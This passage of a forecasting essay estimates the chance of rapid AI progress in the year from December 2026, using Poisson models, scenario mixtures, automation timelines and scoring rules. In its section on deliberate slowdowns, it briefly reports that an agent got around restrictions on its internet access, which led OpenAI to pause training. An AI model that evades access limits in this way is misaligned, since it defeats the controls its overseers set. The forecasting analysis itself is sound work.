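However, public scores would probably miss the early part of such a change. The case against a single step at Anthropic depended on models that outsiders couldn't test, and other companies may also have unreleased models. OpenAI's public scores show no second acceleration, so they are some evidence that its pace hasn't doubled again, but they provide little evidence about its most recent months.

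Company revenue is just as hard to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, notes that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. But some of that growth came from taking business from OpenAI. Todd therefore suggests watching whether Anthropic can keep up its longer-term tenfold yearly growth once it has most of the market. If it can, the whole industry will have sped up. If its growth falls to OpenAI's rate, much of its earlier lead in growth probably came from taking customers.

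In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has since released a record of how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time, urged other companies to do the same, and proposed using this measure to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the training loss. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

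Like the loss, perplexity improves smoothly even when benchmark scores can jump, and companies can keep using it after their models have saturated a benchmark. But to compare models, a company has to test them all on the same hidden text and adjust for differences in how they divide text into tokens. Perplexity also misses gains from reinforcement learning, which may be where AI researchers help most. A faster fall in perplexity would be evidence of faster software progress only if the company also published its training compute, and even then it wouldn't show whether people or AI had found the improvements.

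## What probabilities and error bounds should a forecaster give?

For the twelve months from December 2026, a forecaster could reasonably give about a 7% chance of two or more separate large advances by the strict count, and 15% by the loose count. The chance that Anthropic makes at least as much progress in those twelve months as it would have made in three years at its pre-October 2025 rate is also about 15%. Well-informed people could put that last figure anywhere from 7% to 34%, mostly because they disagree about how soon AI will take over AI research.

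### Counting separate steps

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that steps arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of exactly k steps in a year is then:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If an invented record has 5 steps in 14 years, a forecaster who sets the yearly rate λ to 5/14, or about 0.36, gets a 70% chance of no step next year, 25% for one and 5.0% for two or more.

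This assumes the rate is known, but five events are too few to estimate it precisely, and that uncertainty makes a year with several steps more likely. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7 steps a year. The chance of two or more steps in a year is 0.5% at the low rate and 15.6% at the high one, which averages to 8.0%. If the rate were known to be 0.4, the average of the two, the chance would be 6.2%.

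A forecaster can allow for this by giving the rate a probability distribution of its own. The gamma distribution suits the job because it covers only positive rates and is easy to update. It has two parameters, which work like a number of steps, a, and a number of years, b. After n steps in T years, they become a + n and b + T. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with little other information, starts with half a step and no years. Averaging the Poisson formula over the updated distribution gives:

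P(none) = (T / (T + 1))^(n + ½)

P(one) = P(none) × (n + ½) / (T + 1)

If 5 steps occurred in 14 years, the probability of none in the following year is (14/15)^5.5, or 68%. The probability of exactly one is 25%, which leaves 6.5% for two or more. If steps now arrive 1.9 times as often as before, the forecaster divides the 14 years by 1.9, and the probability of two or more rises to 18%.

The same method gives these results for the actual record:

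| Record | None | One | Two or more | Two or more at 1.9 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 5 in 14 years | 68% | 25% | 6.5% | 18% |
| Strict count, 3 in 14.5 years | 79% | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Loose count, 6 in 14.5 years | 65% | 27% | 8% | 21% |

With the strict count, the 95% range for the yearly rate is 0.06 to 0.55, so even the first digit of these percentages is uncertain.

The last column is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. METR's factor of 1.9 describes how fast one company's scores rose, not how often anyone made a breakthrough. Also, if the forecaster measures large advances against the new, faster trend, an advance must be bigger to count, because a year of prior progress is then a larger gain.

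These rates also cover advances on single tasks, such as protein folding. For general ability, the ECI shows no strict step in 3.25 years, which implies a 2% chance of two or more strict steps next year. That figure comes mostly from the prior, and would rise to 5.5% if the prior started with one step instead of half a step.

### When one breakthrough brings several steps

The Poisson model's weakest assumption is independence. Since o1-preview and o1 came from one new method, it is more realistic to treat the six loose steps as five breakthroughs, one of which brought a second step within months. A forecaster can apply the gamma formula to breakthroughs and then choose the chance that each brings a second step in the same year:

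| Assumption | No steps | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent steps | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| Five breakthroughs, one in five brings a second step | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| Five breakthroughs, half bring a second step | 69% | 12% | 18% |

Clustering makes quiet years and very busy years more likely, and years with one step less likely. If one breakthrough in five brings a second step, the strict figure rises from 3% to 6.5%.

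The electronic components offer a rough check on that one-in-five figure. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's data, 22% of episodes continued into a second year, about twice the share that random timing would produce at the average rate of advance. This is only mild support for clustering, because the 29 hand-picked components may have advanced more often than average.

With clustering at one in five, the strict estimate is 6.5% at the old rate of steps and 14% at 1.9 times that rate. The loose estimate is 11% at the old rate and 23% at the faster one. The central figures of 7% and 15% are closer to the old-rate estimates because nobody has shown that breakthroughs have become more frequent.

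### From a growth rate to next year's gain

Compressed progress requires a different calculation, based on the total gain rather than the number of jumps. It also requires a fixed baseline. The public ECI is now rising 14 points a year, which is already more than two years of progress every year if the baseline is the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for models without reasoning. The forecast here uses Anthropic's rate before October 2025, about 15 AECI points a year, so three years of progress in one means a gain of 45 points in twelve months.

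thezvi quotes METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's recent pace, 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate. Read as a forecast for next year, it would leave only about a 1% chance of reaching 3. But it is a confidence interval on past growth, and a prediction interval has to be wider.

Part of the extra width comes from ordinary scatter. For a straight line fitted to n models, the standard error of a prediction at time t is:

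s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of a model from the line, the tᵢ are the models' dates, and t̄ is their average. The 1 under the root allows for the scatter of the new model, which doesn't shrink as the analyst adds old models. Without it, the formula gives the uncertainty of the line itself. With ten models spread evenly over 18 months and a scatter of 2 points, the 95% interval for the line a year after the last model is ±5.5 points, while the prediction interval for a new model is ±7.2 points.

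Even this formula assumes that the line continues and that the scale stays the same. A forecaster has to add those errors by judgement. It is easiest to do so on the natural logarithm of the pace, where a standard deviation of 0.2 means an error of about 20%:

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted growth rate | 0.20 | Upper half of METR's 95% interval |
| Choice of method | 0.25 | METR's alternative estimates, from 1.1 to 2.9 |
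| Changes to the tests | 0.18 | A scale stretched by a factor of 1.2 |
| A change of pace during the year | 0.35 | One change by a factor of 1.9 in about three and a half years |

Bot Mutiny reports the estimates from alternative methods, and Costa found the factor of 1.2 when METR replaced its task suite. The table treats the range of estimates from METR's methods as a 95% interval, which gives the range more statistical meaning than it has, because METR did not choose those methods at random.

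If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual standard deviations, or about 0.51. With a central estimate of 1.9, that gives a 90% range of 0.8 to 4.4 years of progress at the old pace in the coming year, and an 18% chance of at least three. The errors overlap somewhat, which makes the range too wide. But a bell curve gives very little probability to a complete break with the past, such as full automation, so that case needs its own estimate.

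### The chance that full automation arrives in time

Forethought's estimates of a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of ten, assume full automation, so a forecaster has to multiply them by the chance that it arrives early enough. Automation in October 2027 would leave too little of the twelve months for most of its effects to appear. If it arrives by the end of July, at least four months remain.

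In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's finding, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas, gives July or September. Anthropic's records of how much research it has automated point to late 2027, and the growth in productivity reported by its staff points to mid-2028. Several of these dates fall too late for the window, even though the group expects automation in 2027.

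The table converts four published views into a chance by the end of July, spreading each forecaster's probability evenly over the period the forecast covers. It counts the group's "likely" as 60%. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, considers 2027 somewhat less likely than not, which the table counts as 45%.

| View | Automation by the end of July 2027 | Times 60%, for three years in one | Times 20%, for ten years in one |
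|---|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil, median of 2040 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo in August 2026, 50% before 2029 | 14% | 8% | 3% |
| thezvi | 26% | 16% | 5% |
| AI Futures Project in November 2026 | 35% | 21% | 7% |

The views differ by a factor of about fifteen, far more than any plausible change to the 60%.

The two estimates being multiplied don't quite match, because Forethought's automated researchers are only as capable as the people they replace, while the AI Futures Project's milestone requires AI as good as the best human researchers. AI that meets Forethought's definition should therefore arrive earlier than the table suggests. The estimates are also not independent, because if AI masters research by July, that probably means research is easier to speed up.

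In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who co-wrote the Forethought paper, updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He argues that if extra research labour has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of compute isn't the immediate barrier that some economists describe. Compute could still become a barrier later, and progress might slow if many new methods work only at ever larger scales. His reasoning supports a figure somewhat above 60%, but raising it to 70% would add only one or two percentage points to most of the products in the table.

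### Fast years without full automation

Anthropic could also make three years of progress in one year while people still do part of the research. Its pace would have to average three times the old rate. If the pace starts the year at 1.9 times the old rate and rises by a constant percentage each month, it has to reach about 4.5 times the old rate by the end.

Cotra uses a simple model to estimate what that would require of AI. She treats ability as the product of training compute and better methods, and assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally for finding those methods. AI would then have to make researchers four times as productive to double the pace at which better methods are found.

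If we again assume that the old progress came equally from compute and software, a pace of 1.9 requires software to improve 2.8 times as fast, and a pace of 4.5 requires it to improve 8 times as fast. Squaring those numbers gives productivity gains of about 8 and 64, so AI's contribution would have to grow eightfold in a year, or double every four months. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling within a few months, but only in the informal polls that METR distrusts.

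The true requirement is probably higher because, as Cotra points out, faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A forecaster who assumes that Anthropic will continue at 1.9 times the old rate is therefore already assuming that AI's contribution will grow further.

METR saw no evidence that shortages of ideas, data or compute would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But according to the passages thezvi quotes, METR's understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result.

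The pace could also fall. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% can increase its reinforcement learning fiftyfold without more chips. After that, the company can at most double its reinforcement learning before it has to buy more chips. If this explains much of the recent speed-up, that speed-up will fade unless AI's own contribution replaces it.

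### Combining the scenarios

The forecaster can combine these possibilities in a weighted mixture by giving each scenario a weight, multiplying it by the estimated chance of a fast year in that scenario, and adding up the results. The weights below are judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Scenario | Weight | At least 2 years of progress | At least 3 years | At least 10 years |
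|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies slow down deliberately and lose about three months or more | 15% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| The causes of the recent speed-up run out | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| The present pace continues | 35% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| AI's help keeps growing, without full automation by July | 15% | 75% | 35% | 1% |
| Full automation by the end of July | 10% | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| **Weighted total** | 100% | 40% | 15% | 2% |

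The chances for the middle three scenarios come from average paces of 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6. They use the errors in the earlier table, except the one for a change of pace, which the scenarios now represent. In the last scenario, the progress made in the months before automation and the continued growth in compute roughly offset the time lost, so the 60% doesn't change.

The 10% weight on full automation is lower than three of the four forecasts in the earlier table. Those forecasters assume no deliberate slowdown, and forecasts of this milestone have shifted by years within a few months. METR also found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

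The mixture's median is about 1.8 years of progress at the old pace, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 5. The mixture is consistent with the 18% from the single widened interval, but this is weak confirmation because the two calculations share most of their inputs.

To find the assumption that matters most, a forecaster can change one weight at a time and scale the others to fit:

| Weight changed | Range tried | Chance of at least 3 years |
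|---|---|---|
| Deliberate slowdown | 0% to 40% | 18% to 11% |
| Causes run out | 10% to 50% | 18% to 11% |
| Present pace continues | 15% to 60% | 17% to 13% |
| AI's help keeps growing | 5% to 35% | 13% to 20% |
| Full automation by July | 2% to 35% | 11% to 28% |

Full automation changes the forecast more than twice as much as any other scenario, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability of ten years of progress in one year.

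Changing several weights together widens the range further. A sceptic who puts 2% on full automation, 5% on growing help and 43% on the causes running out gets 7%. Someone who expects rapid automation might put 35% on full automation, 30% on growing help, and 5% each on a slowdown and on the causes running out. That gives 34%.

The chance is lower for the public frontier. Three years of progress at the ECI's current rate would require a gain of 42 points in twelve months, and the public scores have shown no second acceleration. Assuming a typical pace of 1.2 times the trend and the full error of 0.51, the chance is 4%. A small allowance for automation raises it to about 5%.

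### Deliberate slowdowns

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and Forethought leave out deliberate slowdowns, but OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

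A two-week pause hardly affects a yearly forecast, since it would remove only about 4% of a year's gain, and Anthropic's measured pace of 1.9 already includes the company's own pause. A long pause matters much more. To make three years of progress in a year with three lost months, a company would have to progress at four times its old rate for the other nine months, instead of three times the old rate for all twelve.

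Longer pauses are possible but far from certain. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Competing companies that support a slowdown may still not agree on who should stop first. Companies or governments may also respond to an alarming forecast by preventing the progress it describes.

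A single probability doesn't show how the forecast depends on this choice. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which show decision-makers how their actions could change the outcome. In the mixture above, the chance of three years of progress is 18% without a deliberate slowdown and 2% with one. If there is a six-month pause and the year turns out slow, that result tests only the 2% forecast.

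### Progress that the tests miss

A company can also delay a release without delaying its research. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes one such decision, about GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay lowers the public index, though the company may still use the model internally. A forecaster who saw only public scores would have dated Anthropic's progress in METR's three unreleased models months late or missed it.

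Benchmark ceilings also hide fast progress. If ten index points raise a model's score on a test from 50% to 88%, the logistic formula behind the ECI implies that the next ten raise it to 98%, and the ten after that to 99.8%. But if the answer key is wrong on two of the test's 100 questions, no model can reliably score above 98%, so the test can't measure the last ten points of progress. An index built mostly from such tests will understate progress in an unusually fast year more than in a normal one.

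When most of the leading models score near the maximum on the tests, the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain. A measured gain of 2.5 years could then still mean a true gain of 3 years or more, so the forecaster should leave the question open until harder tests are available.

Even an accurate index may not measure what matters to a particular reader. Naam found a gap between benchmarks and real work, so someone planning for effects on ordinary jobs should make a separate forecast for a fixed set of real tasks.

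### Rules for resolving the forecast

The forecaster should publish the rules before the year starts, because several choices could change the result afterwards. Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measuring system, including how testers prompt the model, how much compute they allow it, and which judge scores its answers. He cites evidence that replacing an AI judge can change the scores of unchanged answers.

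The rules for judging compressed progress should specify the version of the index, a saved copy of the data and a fixed value for the old rate. If Epoch AI or Anthropic later recalculates its scores, the judge should recalculate the old rate on the same scale. If the test suite changes, a group of models should be scored on both versions so that the judge can tell a faster pace from a stretched scale.

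For separate steps, the rules need a list of measures fixed in advance, each with at least two earlier results. Otherwise, someone can search hundreds of benchmarks after the event and find a jump. The rules should also define which earlier trends count as reasonable, and whether two steps from one invention count once or twice.

Unreleased models need a separate rule. A judge could date each model by the end of its training if the company discloses that date, and by its release otherwise. Waiting until mid-2028 to declare the final result would give most of the year's models time to become public. If Anthropic stops publishing AECI scores, the question about Anthropic should be void, since neither answer would be justified.

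### Scoring

A good scoring rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, is proper. If a forecaster believes an event has a 15% chance, reporting 15% gives an expected score of 0.1275, while reporting 5% to look sensible gives 0.1375, which is worse.

The logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper and penalises overconfidence more heavily. Lower is better on both:

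| Forecast for a fast year | Brier score if it happens | If it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.16 |

The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for rare but important events. If such an event happens, a forecaster who was almost certain it would not gets a Brier penalty about a third larger than one who said 15%. With the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's penalty is more than twice the second's, and a forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty.

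Ranges need a different scoring rule, one that penalizes width, because an extremely wide range would almost always contain the outcome. For a 90% range, the standard interval score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, so lower scores are better. The range from 0.8 to 5 years scores 4.2 if it contains the outcome. A narrower range from 1.5 to 2.8 years scores 1.3 if the outcome is 2 years, but 9.3 if it is 3.2 years.

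One year gives one result per question, which is far too little to judge a forecaster's calibration. Sarma and colleagues describe the shortage of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field. Forecasting quarterly gains for several companies and indexes would produce results faster, although the errors would still be correlated.

### When to change the numbers

The forecast for separate steps should change slowly. After a year with no step, the strict count becomes 3 in 15.5 years, and the basic chance of two or more in the following year falls from 2.9% to 2.6%. After a year with one step, that chance instead rises to 3.9%. A forecaster who doubles the chance after one impressive model needs a reason beyond the count, such as evidence that the new method will bring further steps.

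The mixture should respond more strongly, because its scenarios imply different results within months. Suppose Anthropic's pace over the first three months is at least 2.5 times the old rate. The forecaster might have given this result a 5% chance under a slowdown, 3% if the causes have run out, 20% at the present pace, 45% if AI's help is growing, and 60% if full automation is on the way. Multiplying each scenario's weight by its chance, then rescaling the weights to sum to 100%, raises the weight on full automation from 10% to 28% and the chance of three years of progress from 15% to 31%. If the pace is below 2.5 times the old rate, the same calculation lowers the chance of three years of progress to 11%.

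Small differences in the early data can greatly change a forecast. When Lifland and colleagues assumed only that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026, their model predicted a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When they also assumed a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates were later, because AI's contribution then seemed to be growing more slowly than in most of the model's other runs. A forecaster therefore needs a series of measurements, not just the latest one.

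Forecasters should use other evidence besides benchmark scores to decide when to revise a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering slower forecasts when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how they divide compute between uses, and what share of research spending goes to AI and computing instead of staff. No single measure is reliable, but they make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, if benchmark scores rise faster while researchers still do the same tasks, a new training method is a more likely cause than automation.

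The first scheduled test is Anthropic's promised analysis of its own pace. A figure near 1.9 would change little, because METR used much of the same data. Monthly estimates of AI's contribution since early 2026 would be much more useful because they could show whether that contribution is still growing.
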